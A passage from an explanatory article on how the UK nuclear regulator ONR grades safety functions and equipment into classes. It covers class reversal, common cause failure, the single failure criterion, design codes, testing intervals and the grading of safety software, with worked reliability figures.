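| How it works | Several cooling loops with pumps, supported by diesel generators | Valves open, then water circulates naturally |
| Order of use | First | Second |
| Reliability | Lower, despite its spare components | Higher |
| Effect on the plant | Less thermal stress, easier return to normal operation | A severe transient that may prevent the plant from returning to service |

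The usual approach would put System X in Class 1, because it acts first, and System Y in Class 2. ONR says reversing the two classes may be acceptable, given the engineering and the difference in reliability.

Suppose, for example, that the fault happens once a year, System X fails once in 100 attempts and System Y fails once in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail together about once in a million years, whichever starts first. The order mainly affects how often the plant goes through the damaging transient. This happens about once in 100 years if System X starts first, and every year if System Y does. The company can therefore start System X first to limit damage to the plant, while relying chiefly on System Y to prevent an accident.

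The rules on support services are another reason to put System Y in Class 1. If System X were in Class 1, its pumps and diesel generators would normally have to be in Class 1 too. With the classes reversed, the most demanding requirements apply to System Y, which has fewer moving parts and needs much less support. Those requirements would cover its valves and whatever makes them open. The designers would probably need more than one valve path, since a single stuck valve shouldn't disable the principal means.

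A System X built to Class 2 may fail more often, so reversing the classes could place more demands on System Y. The fault analysis would have to include those extra demands. The argument for reversing the classes depends on good evidence that natural circulation works under accident conditions. Without that evidence, a company could misuse the example to give the top class to whichever system was cheaper to build to that standard.

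### From equipment to safety measures

A company can currently classify equipment and human actions in two parallel schemes, or use a single scheme that ranks complete safety measures. In its 2026 draft, ONR builds the single scheme into the class definitions. Class 1 would cover any safety measure that forms a principal means of fulfilling a Category A function, and the definitions of Classes 2 and 3 would change in the same way.

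The draft also widens the term "safety measure". ONR's guide describes this as a safety system, a combination of such systems with procedures and operator actions, or a passive feature. The draft definition covers anything that delivers, or helps to deliver, a safety function at any level of defence in depth. It therefore includes a pump in everyday use, an operator's action and a vessel whose shape makes a nuclear chain reaction impossible.

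This changes little for many passive features. A shielding wall, for example, already had a class because it is a structure. The change has more effect on human actions, which now take the class of the whole measure. ONR's consultation document doesn't discuss the reasons for the change.

Suppose a Category A function depends mainly on an operator who hears an alarm and opens a valve. Under the draft, the valve and the operator's action would both be in Class 1, and so would the alarm, because the action depends on it. If the valve fails once in 10,000 attempts but the operator misses the alarm once in 100, the alarm, operator and valve together fail about once in 100. A safety case that described only the valve would make the protection look about 100 times more reliable than it is.

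Such arrangements should be rare, because ONR prefers passive and automatic measures. In the draft, ONR also expects that no critical safety function at a power reactor should need human intervention for about 30 minutes after a fault, unless the company can justify earlier intervention.

Where a company does rely on a person, the draft doesn't specify what a Class 1 action requires in practice. The technical guide gives no specific method for classifying human actions and refers inspectors to separate guidance on human reliability and procedures. The draft principle on qualification is a starting point, because it now applies to all safety measures and calls for a physical demonstration, where practical, that the measure works within the time the safety case allows. For an operator, that could mean a timed exercise in a control room simulator.

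## When may a class be lowered, split or shared between systems?

Class 1 equipment is hard to build, and with some technologies a company may be unable to meet the standard. To reduce the burden, it can put only part of an item in the high class, rely on several lower-class systems together, or rely more heavily on a different system that is easier to build well. Any of these can be sound engineering, but a company can also use them to avoid the standard that the function requires.

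### Splitting an item between classes

The split between the shielding tank's Class 1 pipework and its Class 3 filter and sensors is sound because ONR separates the two functions before it considers the parts. A company that started with the parts could call the sensors unimportant just because they were cheap. ONR also expects companies to classify equipment at the same level of detail as they categorise functions.

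Splitting a function reduces the burden only where the parts differ in what happens when they fail. The over-temperature trip on the electric furnace measures the temperature, decides whether it is too high and disconnects the power. A company could call these three separate functions, but the furnace could still rupture if any one of them failed, so all three would be in Category A and the equipment for each would stay in Class 1. The tank is different because dirty water and lost water harm people to very different degrees.

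The split also has to last for the life of the plant. Replacing the Class 3 filter element may mean opening the Class 1 boundary around it, and the staff who close it again need to work to the Class 1 standard. Years later, an engineer might also connect a low-water alarm to the Class 3 sensors. If the safety case then relies on that alarm to get an operator out of the room, the company has to reconsider the sensors' class, because they now help protect someone from a fatal dose. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, similarly treats an alarm that prompts an operator to make a routine adjustment as part of the control system, and one that calls for safety action after a fault as a safety system.

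Sharing components can greatly reduce the reliability that a company can claim for a safety system. ONR expects a Class 1 system to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 demands, a Class 2 system between once in 100 and once in 1,000, and a Class 3 system between once in 10 and once in 100. If a safety system shares components with equipment that does another job, ONR generally limits the claim to about one failure in 10 demands, unless the company can justify a better figure. This is because the other equipment may affect the safety system in unexpected ways, or someone may modify it without noticing the effect on the safety system. A designer who runs a Class 1 trip and an everyday function on the same components to save money could therefore claim only the lowest reliability in the Class 3 range.

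### Why weaker systems rarely add up to Class 1

If the furnace has an overheating fault once in ten years and its Class 1 trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the bursting discs have to act only once in 10,000 years. If the discs fail once in 100 demands, the furnace ruptures about once in a million years.

A company might use the same figures to argue for a lower class for the trip. Together, the trip and the discs fail only once in 100,000 demands, so the company might group them with the fire alarm and the filtered cell as one "overall system" that prevents an overheating fault from releasing radioactivity. It could claim that this system meets the Class 1 standard even if no single part does. ONR identifies this argument as the main pitfall in the furnace example and tells inspectors to treat it with caution.

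One weakness is that multiplying the failure rates assumes that the systems fail independently. In a common cause failure, a single cause disables several items at once. Suppose two systems each fail 10 times in 1,000 demands, and one of those ten is a common cause failure that disables both. The other nine failures in each system coincide only by chance, about 0.08 times in 1,000 demands (0.009 × 0.009 × 1,000). Adding the shared failure gives about 1.1 joint failures in 1,000 demands.

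| Number of similar systems, each failing once in 100 demands | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The shared failures make the pair about 11 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. A third copy barely helps, because the shared cause disables that one too. In the 2026 draft, ONR likewise says that the possibility of common cause failure limits overall reliability, "not the number of redundant trains".

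The figure of one-tenth is only an illustration. ONR doesn't give a standard proportion in its guide, and expects the company to justify the one it uses. The result is sensitive to that choice. Two systems that each fail once in 100 demands can together reach the bottom of the Class 1 range only if shared causes account for less than about 9% of their failures. They can reach one joint failure in 10,000 demands only if none of their failures have shared causes.

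### Where shared causes come from

In ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), inspectors have a list of four kinds of dependency to look for:

- functional, such as two pumps that use the same electricity supply;
- spatial, such as two pumps in a room that could flood;
- inherent, such as two valves of the same design with the same weakness;
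- human, such as a maintenance team that makes the same mistake on both pumps.

These dependencies can affect equipment that looks separate on a drawing. ONR describes a generating site where corrosion affected many safety systems because inspection and maintenance arrangements were inadequate. Some systems were so corroded that people debated whether they would still work. ONR also cites the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which one event disrupted safety systems across the site despite their diversity and separation. It concludes that safety systems should not all rely on a common electricity supply or any other single driving mechanism.

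The main defences are to use different kinds of equipment and to keep them apart. Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction, as can injecting water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, and a fault that jams the rods need not affect the injection. Fire barriers between diesel generators, or separate buildings for them, stop one fire from disabling them all. ONR also suggests using different maintenance teams and wants companies, where reasonably practicable, to avoid buying safety-related equipment and its parts from the same sub-supplier.

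If a third system in the example still fails once in 100 demands but shares no causes of failure with the other two, all three fail together about 1.1 times in 100,000 demands, almost 100 times less often than if the third were another copy. In practice, a company can seldom be sure that two systems share no causes of failure, so ONR expects a limit on the reliability claimed for any single system, however much spare equipment it contains. The limit is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000. Where all the equipment is of the same kind, ONR normally accepts no claim better than one in 10,000, and wants a reason for the lack of diversity if the claim is better than one in 1,000.

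A shared cause of failure can also be a reason to classify separate systems together. If two pumps stand in the same room, one fire could destroy both, so ONR accepts that it may be better to treat them as a single combination. The analyst then has to assess the pair as one item and include the fire in the assessment.

### When two Class 2 systems may be enough

ONR may make an exception to the rule against replacing one Class 1 system with two Class 2 systems where the substitution is unavoidable, for example because the company has no other reasonably practicable way of achieving the function or the safety performance. The company must then justify its claim that the two systems together can achieve the integrity of the Class 1 system they replace.

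Some pairs could pass that test numerically. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, at the top of the Class 2 range, and a tenth of the failures share a cause, the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, which is well inside the Class 1 range. The company would still have to show that each system performed that well and that no more than a tenth of the failures shared a cause. It would also have to address expectations that don't depend on the failure rate, such as surviving any single random failure, which lower-class systems need not do.

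ONR asks inspectors to pay special attention to four matters when a company relies on several low-integrity systems:

- The company should assume that common cause failures exist unless it can clearly establish that they don't.
- The reliability figures should be accurate, or pessimistic where they are uncertain.
- The company should guarantee that no system is knowingly out of service when the plant could need it.
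- Staff should continue to recognise the importance of each system throughout its life.

The condition on availability can change the result substantially. The original pair fails 1.1 times in 1,000 demands when both systems are available. If one is out for maintenance for a tenth of the year, the plant depends during that time on a system that fails once in 100 demands. Averaged over the year, protection then fails about twice in 1,000 demands, nearly double the original rate.

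The condition on recognition is harder to quantify. A maintenance manager who sees two Class 2 labels may reasonably treat either system as a backup and postpone its repair, even though the safety case relies on the two together as the equivalent of Class 1. A single Class 1 label makes that mistake less likely.

The 2026 draft contains a related allowance for safety systems that use software or programmable logic. If a company cannot show that one system is reliable enough, ONR says the company may design diverse systems to reduce the reliability target for each. The company should be able to show that the systems don't share systematic faults, such as the same programming error, for example because they use different technologies. ONR doesn't say that the systems may also move to a lower class, so the general rule probably still applies.

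### Why containment cannot make up for a weaker trip

ONR wants companies to classify protective and mitigating measures separately rather than add them together, even if every part is independent, because the two do different jobs. The furnace's trip and bursting discs prevent a rupture, whereas its fire alarm and filtered cell limit the harm after one.

This example leaves out the discs. If a company replaces the Class 1 trip with a Class 2 trip and relies on a Class 3 filtered cell to compensate, the furnace still overheats once in ten years.

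| | Class 1 trip alone | Class 2 trip and Class 3 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Trip fails | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 100 demands |
| Furnace ruptures | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Cell fails | No cell | 1 in 10 ruptures |
| Rupture with no containment | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

The furnace with the weaker trip ruptures ten times as often, and after each rupture people have to deal with a contaminated cell. The company might still claim that the two designs are equally safe, because the last row is the same for both. The comparison also favours the company, because the furnace in ONR's example already has a filtered cell. If the company kept the Class 1 trip as well as the cell, a rupture without containment would happen only once in 100,000 years.

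ONR would require a robust justification for such a substitution, because it weakens the control of faults (level 3 of defence in depth) and relies instead on measures that limit an accident (level 4). Designers shouldn't relax an earlier level just because a later one exists.

Inspectors can expose the substitution by examining the accident twice, as ONR recommends. In the first sequence, the cell fails and the operator could receive a fatal dose. The analyst treats the cell as another safety system that must fail for the accident to happen. In the second, the cell works and the dose is lower. The analyst then gives the cell no further credit and asks whether the trip makes this smaller accident rare enough. A company that reported only the combined figure would leave out the second sequence, where the result depends on the weaker trip. With two mitigating measures, such as the cell and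 the alarm, the analyst must consider four combinations of success and failure.

### Relying on protection instead of control

The third way to reduce the burden keeps the same systems but changes their classes. ONR illustrates it with a very low-power experimental reactor. The reactor uses water as a moderator, which slows neutrons down so that the chain reaction can continue. Researchers use it to measure many patterns of neutrons in the core, so it has several control rods that a computer adjusts finely.

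Two protection systems back up the computer. The primary system monitors the neutron level and other signals, and cuts power to the electromagnets that hold the rods, which then fall into the core. The secondary system uses a different type of neutron signal and opens valves that drain the water. Either system can shut the reactor down without the other.

Controlling the chain reaction is a Category A function here because of the risk to an operator. The computer performs this function almost continuously, so under the normal rules it is the principal means and belongs in Class 1. But a company may be unable to show that such complex technology is reliable enough for Class 1. In that case, if the company can show that computer control is unavoidable, ONR accepts that one possible approach is to lower the class of the control system and raise the classes of the protection systems to match.

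| System | Initial class | Failure rate at the weak end of that class | Revised class | Failure rate at the weak end of that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer control | 1 | Once in 1,000 years | 3 | Once in 10 years |
| Primary protection (falling rods) | 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 1 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Secondary protection (draining the water) | 3 | 1 in 10 demands | 2 | 1 in 100 demands |

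If the failures are independent, all three systems fail together once in a million years under either arrangement. The arrangements differ in which claims the company has to prove. If the company keeps the initial classes but the computer actually loses control once in ten years, all three systems fail together once in 10,000 years, 100 times as often as the safety case states. Under the revised classes, the safety case already assumes that the computer fails that often.

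A low class can be appropriate for a control system that seems to work very well, because ONR distinguishes a system's dependability, meaning how much reliance it could bear, from dependence, meaning how much reliance the safety case places on it. The difference between them is the safety margin, which should be larger when the true reliability is less certain. Putting the computer in Class 3 means that the plant should still be safe if the computer fails once in ten years, not that it is predicted to fail that often.

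### What the protection must then provide

The revised classes are sound only if a fault in the computer can't disable the protection. If a safety system is part of the control system whose failure starts the fault, ONR gives it no credit unless the company can show that the connection will not stop it from working. A shutdown program on the same computer would therefore normally get no credit, whatever class the company gave it.

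Even in ONR's reactor, control and protection share one set of rods, which the computer moves and the primary system drops. A bent rod might neither respond to the computer nor fall. The secondary system covers this weakness because it drains the water, which does not depend on the rods. The rods and their electromagnets help to deliver the primary protection, so they would normally take its Class 1, even though the computer that moves them is in Class 3.

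Raising the two protection systems by one class also brings stricter expectations. At the rates in the table, they would fail together once in 100,000 demands. For claims in that range, ONR expects diverse equipment and a detailed analysis of common cause failures, and advises against relying solely on software. ONR would also generally expect at least two diverse systems for a fault as frequent as once in ten years. Falling rods and draining water are well suited to this because they stop the reaction in different ways.

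The control system still has to meet some requirements. In its draft principles, ONR says that faults in systems used for normal operation should not make excessive demands on safety systems or take them beyond their capability. For instance, if the computer could withdraw every rod at once, the neutron level might rise faster than the protection could respond. The company would have to limit how fast the rods can move or provide faster protection. It should also be very cautious about adding more everyday control systems to reduce the demand on the protection, because ONR finds their reliability and independence difficult to establish.

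The change may cost less than the table suggests. ONR notes that faults that don't involve the computer could also increase the reaction, and that these may require Class 1 and Class 2 protection anyway. If so, keeping the computer in Class 1 would add to the company's costs without saving it money on protection.

### The objection that prevention should come first

The revised reactor has its weakest class at the early levels of defence and its strongest at level 3, which appears to conflict with a basic preference in nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements for power plants, which ONR quotes, state that "the first, or at most the second, level of defence" should be able to prevent an escalation, as far as is practicable. In its draft, ONR likewise wants reliable barriers early in the sequence to reduce the demands on later ones.

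The objection has some force because shutdowns carry their own risks. ONR warns that when a safety system shuts a plant down too often without good cause, staff have to restart the plant more often, which is a more dangerous mode of operation, and come under pressure to resume work before they have resolved the fault. A poor control system could cause similar problems by making genuine shutdowns more frequent. A reactor that needs its protection system every ten years is therefore less desirable than one that needs it every 1,000 years, even if the calculated accident rate is the same.

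The objection is a reason to make the control system as good as is reasonably practicable within a lower class, but it doesn't justify a Class 1 label that the company can't support with evidence. ONR gives Class 3 only as an example, so a company that could build the computer system to Class 2 at reasonable cost would struggle to defend anything less.

ONR leaves companies to decide how to write this trade-off into their schemes. They can adjust the categories of the two functions or add guidance on when a protection system counts as the principal means. Adding guidance seems preferable, because changing the category would imply that the harm from losing control of the reaction depends on which system the company relies on, when it is the same either way.

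A company can shift the safety burden to protective measures only if they have time to act. The shielding tank's pipework has to stay in Class 1 because a leak could harm an operator quickly and the example includes no second system that could replace the water. A reactor's pressure boundary, which holds the coolant in, poses a similar problem on a larger scale because a company cannot practicably install a spare. For such items, ONR's draft focuses on preventing defects and showing that the structure can tolerate any that remain.

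## What does a higher class demand in design, quality and testing?

A higher class brings stricter rules throughout an item's life, from the design code and the factory's quality system to the tests staff carry out decades later. For a Class 1 system, the company must also show that no single failure can disable it. The rules don't tighten evenly from class to class, though. In one UK reactor design, some Class 1 and Class 2 valves follow the same design code, and the rules relax noticeably only at Class 3.

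### How a class becomes a set of requirements

A class has no practical effect until the company links it to specific engineering requirements. Under principle ECS.3 of the current SAPs, ONR expects companies to design, manufacture, install, commission, maintain, test and inspect equipment to codes and standards that suit its class. ECS.4 and ECS.5 cover equipment that has no suitable code. EQU.1 covers qualification, the evidence that equipment will work throughout its life in the conditions it will meet, including accidents.

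The 2026 draft puts all the expectations about codes into one principle, ECS.7, and moves qualification to ECS.9. ECS.8 covers substantiation, in which the company shows that a safety measure can do its job, using calculations, models and, where appropriate, independent reviews. ONR expects the depth of this work to reflect the class.

ONR's guide uses a similar list from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association. For each class, a scheme should identify the codes, the quality requirements, and whether the equipment needs emergency power and qualification for its environment. It should also state which systems the fault analysis may assume are available. An engineer who sees "Class 2" on a drawing should therefore be able to look up what to order and how to test it.

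### What reliability each class implies

The reliability ranges mentioned earlier are for equipment that waits for a demand. ONR gives matching yearly failure frequencies for equipment that runs continuously.

| Class | Probability of failure on demand | Failure frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ (once in 1,000 to 100,000 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ (1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ (once in 100 to 1,000 years) |
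| 3 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² (1 in 10 to 1 in 100) | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² (once in 10 to 100 years) |

For normal operating equipment that runs only part of the time, ONR expects companies to calculate the failure frequency as if it ran all year. Suppose a fan runs for a tenth of the year and fails once in 50 years. It has failed after only five years of running, so its frequency is about 0.2 failures a year, which is too high for Class 3. Counting all 50 years would give 0.02 a year, which is comfortably within Class 3.

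The table stops at 1 in 100,000. This is also the best claim that ONR normally accepts for a single system, because of common cause failures. The limit is ONR's judgement of what current data and methods can support for a simple system, and ONR doesn't rule out a better claim in exceptional circumstances if the data improve. A new or complex Class 1 system may struggle to support a claim better than the weakest figure in its range.

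If the reliability of an item falls outside the range for its class, the company should investigate and justify the difference. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012) describes how two French companies planned to do this. It is a pre-construction safety report for the UK version of the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor. After assigning the classes by engineering rules, the analysts compare the reliability of each group of equipment in the probabilistic safety analysis with the range for its class:

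- If the equipment is less reliable than the range but the plant still meets its targets for accident risk to the public, the class stays the same.
- If the analysis assumes better reliability than the range, the analysts have to justify the figure. Where the gap is large, they put a figure from the range into the model and see how much the risk rises. A significant rise may lead to a higher class.
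- If the plant needs a system to fail less than once in 100,000 demands, it probably needs a different kind of system as a backup.

An analysis might assume that a Class 3 pump fails once in 500 demands. Changing this to once in 100, the best figure in the Class 3 range, makes every accident sequence that depends on the pump five times as frequent. If that increase matters to the total risk, the company can no longer treat the pump as an ordinary Class 3 item. Similarly, EDF and AREVA put their non-computerised safety system, a backup to the digital controls, in Class 2 because of the reliability they claimed for it. The system served a Category C function and would otherwise have been in Class 3.

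A class does not prove that equipment is reliable, and operating records often can't either. An emergency pump that starts in every monthly test for 40 years has 480 successes. This supports a claim of about one failure in 160 demands with 95% confidence, which is only in the Class 2 range. Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful tests, or 250 years. Records from many similar pumps can help, but for highly reliable equipment the company also has to rely on evidence about the quality of its design, manufacture and maintenance.

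### The single failure criterion

The single failure criterion is one of the clearest differences between Class 1 and the classes below it. It requires that the principal means of delivering a Category A function should still work after any single random failure. Under principle EDR.4, ONR applies the criterion with any equipment out of service that the rules allow to be, and accepts departures only in exceptional circumstances.

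The criterion largely determines how many pumps a Class 1 cooling system needs. If one pump can do the whole job, the company needs a second in case the first fails, and a third if it wants to take a pump out for maintenance while the reactor is running. If each pump can do only half the job, the company needs four: two to cool the reactor, one to cover a failure and one to cover maintenance. It could use fewer if it did maintenance only when the plant didn't need the system.

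Adding pumps isn't enough if one failure can spread. ONR counts everything that follows from a failure as part of that failure. If a burst pipe on one pump floods the pump beside it, ONR treats the loss of both pumps as a single failure. For the UK EPR, EDF and AREVA require physical separation wherever they apply the single failure criterion.

They treat Class 2 equipment less strictly. In the first line of protection against a fault, a Class 2 group doesn't need spare equipment of its own if another safety function can cover its failure. In the diverse line, which backs up the first, they don't apply the criterion at all, because the two lines already do the job in different ways.

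The criterion doesn't work for items that can't have a spare, such as a reactor's pressure vessel. Where the plant can't tolerate a failure, the 2026 draft allows a "highest reliability" argument, in which the company provides evidence strong enough to justify leaving the failure out of the design basis. ONR calls this approach demanding, typically expects it only for robust passive items, and prefers designs that don't depend on it.

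The draft also words the criterion a little more flexibly. ONR asks companies to justify departures where tolerance of a single failure is not reasonably practicable, rather than allowing them only in exceptional circumstances. A company could try to use the new wording to argue that another pump would cost too much, but it would still have to make that argument in its safety case.

### When a non-nuclear code is good enough

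An engineering code sets out how to calculate loads, which materials to use, and how to make and inspect the finished item. For Classes 1 and 2, ONR expects appropriate nuclear, national or international codes, and prefers nuclear ones because they lead to more cautious designs. For Class 3, a company should use a suitable non-nuclear code if no appropriate nuclear code exists. ONR's more detailed guide also allows a non-nuclear code where a nuclear one would be disproportionate. The company still has to show that the chosen code is adequate for the functions a failure could affect.

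Class 1 equipment can also be designed to non-nuclear codes. In the UK EPR report, EDF and AREVA list a non-nuclear mechanical code for one Class 1 ventilation and air-conditioning system. It serves the rooms that house electrical, instrumentation and control equipment, but not the main control room. Under the draft SAPs, a company would be expected to justify such a choice. ONR is particularly concerned when the reliability data come from equipment that was designed or built differently. For instance, a fan's record in office buildings may be a poor guide to how it performs after an earthquake.

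EDF and AREVA allow some Class 3 equipment to depart from their usual design requirements altogether. Their example is equipment in the turbine part of the plant that already meets an industrial standard. They would consider whether it can perform its safety function with little or no change from normal operation, whether the initiating fault would affect it, and whether it makes more than a negligible contribution to reducing risk. The equipment would still need quality assurance.

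If no code fits, ONR expects the company to adapt one written for similar equipment with similar safety significance. Failing that, the company should use experience, tests or analysis to show that the item will perform to the level its class implies. It should also avoid combining codes for the same aspect of an item. For example, one code may allow higher stresses because it requires more inspection, while another requires less inspection because its stress limits are lower. A designer who combined the first code's stress limits with the second's inspection requirements would lose the safety margin of both.

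### One kind of valve in three classes

When the normal water supply is lost, the UK EPR's emergency feedwater system supplies water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The system has isolation valves in all three classes, and each valve opens or closes a pipe. EDF and AREVA wrote their report before construction, so the table shows the design requirements, not the valves later installed at any power station.

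| | Class 1 valve | Class 2 valve | Class 3 valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | On the pipe that feeds an emergency pump | On the pipe that connects the pumps to other tanks | On the pipe that refills the tanks |
| Function category | A | B | C |
| Design code | RCC-M, level 3 | RCC-M, level 3 | Non-nuclear |
| Earthquake | Must still do its job afterwards | Must still do its job afterwards | Must still do its job afterwards |
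| Single failure | System must tolerate it | Function must tolerate it, if in the first line of protection | Not normally required |
| Qualification for accident conditions | Required | Required | Required |
| Quality system | Nuclear | Nuclear | Industrial, or nuclear where applicable |
| Inspection and testing in service | Required, at the stricter grade | Required, at the stricter grade | Required, at a lower grade |

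RCC-M is a French code for mechanical equipment in nuclear plants. Level 1 is the strictest of its three levels. The Class 3 valve can instead follow European standards for ordinary pressure equipment.

As components, the Class 1 and Class 2 valves have almost the same requirements, and a manufacturer could probably make both on the same production line. The main differences are in the systems around them, such as how much spare equipment each system has and how reliable it must be as a whole. For Class 3, the design code changes and the manufacturer may be able to use an ordinary industrial quality system. EDF and AREVA also grade manufacturing supervision and product records by class, but their report gives separate levels only for the quality system.

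Some Class 3 equipment still has to work after an earthquake. EDF and AREVA normally exempt the class from this requirement, but they make an exception for systems that may have to keep the reactor safely shut down for between 24 and 72 hours. Refilling the tanks probably falls under this exception, since an emergency pump needs water to work. By contrast, a Class 3 valve on a line that sprays water to lower the reactor's pressure may stop working in an earthquake, as long as it doesn't damage equipment that has to survive.

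The design code also depends on more than class. Another Class 1 valve in the feedwater system, on the pipe to the steam generator, must meet level 2 of RCC-M, one level stricter than the valve in the table. EDF and AREVA set a minimum level by class, then raise it for items that help confine radioactive material. Even a Class 3 item needs a stricter specification if its failure could release fluid that is both above 1 million becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre and more than 1,000 times as radioactive as its surroundings. Class reflects how much the plant relies on an item to do its job, and the rule for confining radioactive material covers the harm a leak could cause.

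### Testing before and after installation

Qualification starts before an item reaches the plant. ONR expects companies to type test equipment, which means testing it comprehensively under conditions at least as severe as the worst it is designed to withstand. For example, a valve that has to close in hot steam after a pipe breaks should be tested in hot steam. Companies should also use the tests to look for design faults and check the manufacturer's production methods. If a company can't reproduce the worst conditions, it should combine the available test results with further analysis.

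The current SAPs call for a physical demonstration that each item can do its job under the conditions and within the time that the safety case assumes. The 2026 draft adds the qualifier "where practical". Some accident conditions are hard to recreate, so the change may simply reflect a real limit, but inspectors will need to check that companies don't use it to avoid difficult tests.

After installation, commissioning tests show whether the finished plant works as designed. Staff test individual components first and then whole systems, and do as much of the testing as they can before bringing in radioactive material. ONR warns against relying on these tests as the main way of finding errors. By then a mistake may be built into the plant and hard to correct, and a test covers only a few of the situations that the plant could face.

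How often a company tests equipment also affects the reliability it can claim. Suppose an emergency pump develops a hidden fault about once in ten years, and staff find and repair it at the next test. On average, the fault stays hidden for half the interval between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly the fault rate multiplied by half the interval.

| Test interval | Approximate probability of failure on demand | Matching range |
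|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 20 | Class 3 |
| One month | 1 in 240 | Class 2 |
| One week | 1 in 1,040 | Class 1, just |

This assumes that each test reveals every fault. If the weekly test misses a tenth of them, and staff find those only at an overhaul every ten years, the probability rises to about 1 in 20. The weekly tests are then about as good as yearly tests that find everything. ONR expects companies to justify how well their tests reveal failures, and to test the complete system where they reasonably can. A test that starts the pump but never opens its valve could miss a faulty valve. Companies also have to consider whether a test could itself cause a fault, so more testing isn't always safer.

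Maintenance and modifications can undo equipment's original qualification. If a valve passed its steam test with one kind of seal, fitting another could invalidate that result. ONR therefore expects companies to grade proposed changes by the category of the functions and the class of the equipment involved. They should also inspect or requalify equipment after any event that might have damaged it. This requires records of how each item was made, tested and repaired, possibly going back decades.

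### Evidence and independent review

For a higher class, the company must provide stronger evidence that its tests and calculations are sound. The draft principle on substantiation lists three tasks: verifying the inputs, validating the methods of analysis and confirming that the results meet the acceptance criteria. ONR doesn't specify how much of each task a class requires. For a Class 3 pipe support, a company might reasonably have a colleague check a standard calculation. For a Class 1 support, it might ask a separate team to repeat the calculation with different software.

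How much independent review a safety case needs depends on the overall nuclear risk, not on the class of any one item. Risk and class usually rise together, but a small laboratory could have one Class 1 item and still need less review than a power station. For equipment without good reliability data, ONR expects the company to examine the scientific and technical issues, look at comparable cases and keep up with new information. If the item is complex, the company may also need an independent third-party assessment. Software needs further evidence because design errors in a program don't occur at random like wear in a pump.

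The SAPs don't specify how many reviewers or hours each class requires, so two companies could use the same labels and do very different amounts of checking. An inspector who wants to compare them has to look at what checking each company did.

### What an unclassified item still needs

Equipment with no safety class still has to meet ordinary safety law. ONR lists the regulations on pressure systems, lifting equipment and work equipment among those that apply to nuclear operators as to any other employer. An unclassified compressed air tank, for example, has to be safe for the people who work near it.

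EDF and AREVA don't require a specific quality management system for unclassified equipment in the UK EPR, but some of it has to meet nuclear requirements because of its location. The normal lighting has no safety class, yet they require it not to damage essential equipment in an earthquake. Their rule applies this requirement only to classified components, so an engineer who read the rule without checking the equipment list could overlook the lighting.

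An unclassified system can also matter more than its designers expected. If one appears in the probabilistic safety analysis, EDF and AREVA compare its reliability with the risk in much the same way as they do for classified equipment. A system that noticeably affects the accident risk probably should have been classified.

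## How is software graded when its reliability is hard to measure?

Software is assigned to the same three classes as pumps and valves, but a company can seldom measure how often software will fail. ONR therefore judges it mainly on how well the supplier built it and on what an independent team finds in the finished program. Software in a higher class needs more of both kinds of evidence. Testing can also provide a numerical estimate of reliability, but supporting the highest reliability claim that ONR accepts for a single computer system takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

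### Why software doesn't fail like a pump

A spare pump improves reliability because two identical pumps rarely wear out on the same day. Software fails when it receives a combination of inputs that its designers handled wrongly, and it fails again whenever that combination returns. Four copies of a program all contain the same mistake, and they are likely to fail at the same time because they monitor the same plant. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, therefore gives spare copies only limited credit for improving the reliability of software.

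Failure records for the electronic parts don't help much either, because they describe random breakages, not mistakes in the program. Even a program's own record may not apply when the program is used in a different system. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which failed in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 accelerated harder.

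Engineers can usually infer how a physical structure will behave between the values they have tested. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will hold 15. A program that responds correctly at 10 °C and 20 °C may still fail at 15 °C, because a wrong instruction can apply to that value alone.

Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues report that many serious design faults come from misunderstanding what the system was supposed to do. They conclude that nobody can credibly claim that even a fairly modest program is perfect.

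Because software reliability is hard to measure, ONR expects a company to assume that a safety system that depends on software fails in about 3 of every 10 demands, unless the company can strongly justify a better figure. The best figure that ONR considers justifiable with current techniques is one failure in 10,000 demands, ten times worse than its usual limit for simpler equipment.

### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

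ONR asks for two bodies of evidence, which it calls the "legs" of the justification. The first, production excellence, shows that the supplier specified, built and checked the system well. The second, independent confidence-building, is a separate examination of the finished product. Both come from principle ESS.27 of the current SAPs.

Suppose the over-temperature trip on the electric furnace used a computer. For production excellence, the supplier would follow recognised software standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who didn't write the specification or the design would check each stage. After installation, the company would show that the trip works with the real furnace, using a test devised by people who had no part in specifying, designing or making the trip.

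For independent confidence-building, a team from outside the supplier would examine the final version of the software, preferably with different methods. The team might study the code without running it (static analysis) and run it to observe the results (dynamic testing). It would also check how the supplier had worked and whether the supplier's tests were adequate.

ONR normally wants the independent team to start only after the supplier has finished its own checks and corrections. If the team then finds many faults, the company has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent work to show that the corrected system is sound. This is because a supplier that missed many faults has probably missed others that the team didn't find either.

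Strong evidence in one leg can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. Excellent tests wouldn't make up for the lack of a proper specification, because nobody could say what the right results were.

### Filling gaps in the production record

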